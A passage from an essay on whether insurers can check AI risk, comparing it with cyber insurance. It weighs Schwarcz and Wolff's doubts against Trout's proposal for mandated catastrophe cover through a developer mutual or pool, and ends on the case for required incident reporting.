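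Several of the causes seem to apply to AI insurance too. Companies have little reason to publicize AI failures, so insurers have few losses to learn from. The systems change quickly, which makes last year's losses a poor guide to next year's. Insurers competing for a new line of business will again be reluctant to demand expensive inspections. Experts also disagree about which AI safeguards work, whereas in cybersecurity most would at least recommend multi-factor authentication. Because many businesses rely on the same few AI models, one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once, as a failure at a major cloud provider could.

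Other features of cyber risk may not apply to AI. A cyber insurer usually faces an attacker who adapts to new defenses, while many AI accidents will involve no attacker. Some AI accidents will also be hard to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may do well with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to collect data on them. They are much less hopeful about chatbots that give dangerous advice or software agents that transfer money wrongly, and least hopeful about rare catastrophes.

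Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the answer, replies that insurers don't need precise prices to be useful. They can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a safeguard, as cyber insurers do with companies that lack multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium that rises with the scale of a company's operations would discourage it from deploying risky systems too widely. He also argues that cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well, since their loss ratio was only 32.4 percent in the year of NotPetya. He attributes the ransomware surge largely to the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff date it to 2019 and 2020, so it seems to have begun before most people were working from home.

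The two sides disagree less about cyber insurance than they appear to. Trout concedes that good overall pricing is weak evidence that insurers can tell a careful policyholder from a careless one. His hopes for AI depend on a different kind of market, in which the law would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies that large, so either the developers would have to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) or the government would make insurers form a joint pool.

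This design would remove two of the obstacles that cyber insurers faced. A developer could not switch to a laxer insurer if there were only one, and a $2 billion risk is large enough to justify sending engineers to inspect it. Trout's model is nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. Its engineers know fairly well what a safe reactor looks like, but nobody yet has comparable knowledge of advanced AI systems, and having a single insurer wouldn't provide it. A mutual could borrow experts from the developers, as Trout suggests, but the developers would then both own the insurer and employ its inspectors.

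Without such a law, insurers seem more inclined to stop covering AI risks than to regulate the companies they insure. By April 2026, state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). An exclusion may still make a developer more careful, but the insurer won't check the developer's work.

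Schwarcz and Wolff would rather governments require audits, tests and reports of AI incidents now. Congress waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, after years of hoping insurers would collect the data. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators will find it as hard as insurers do to decide which safeguards to require. But regulators can compel companies to report what went wrong, and insurers could use those reports too.
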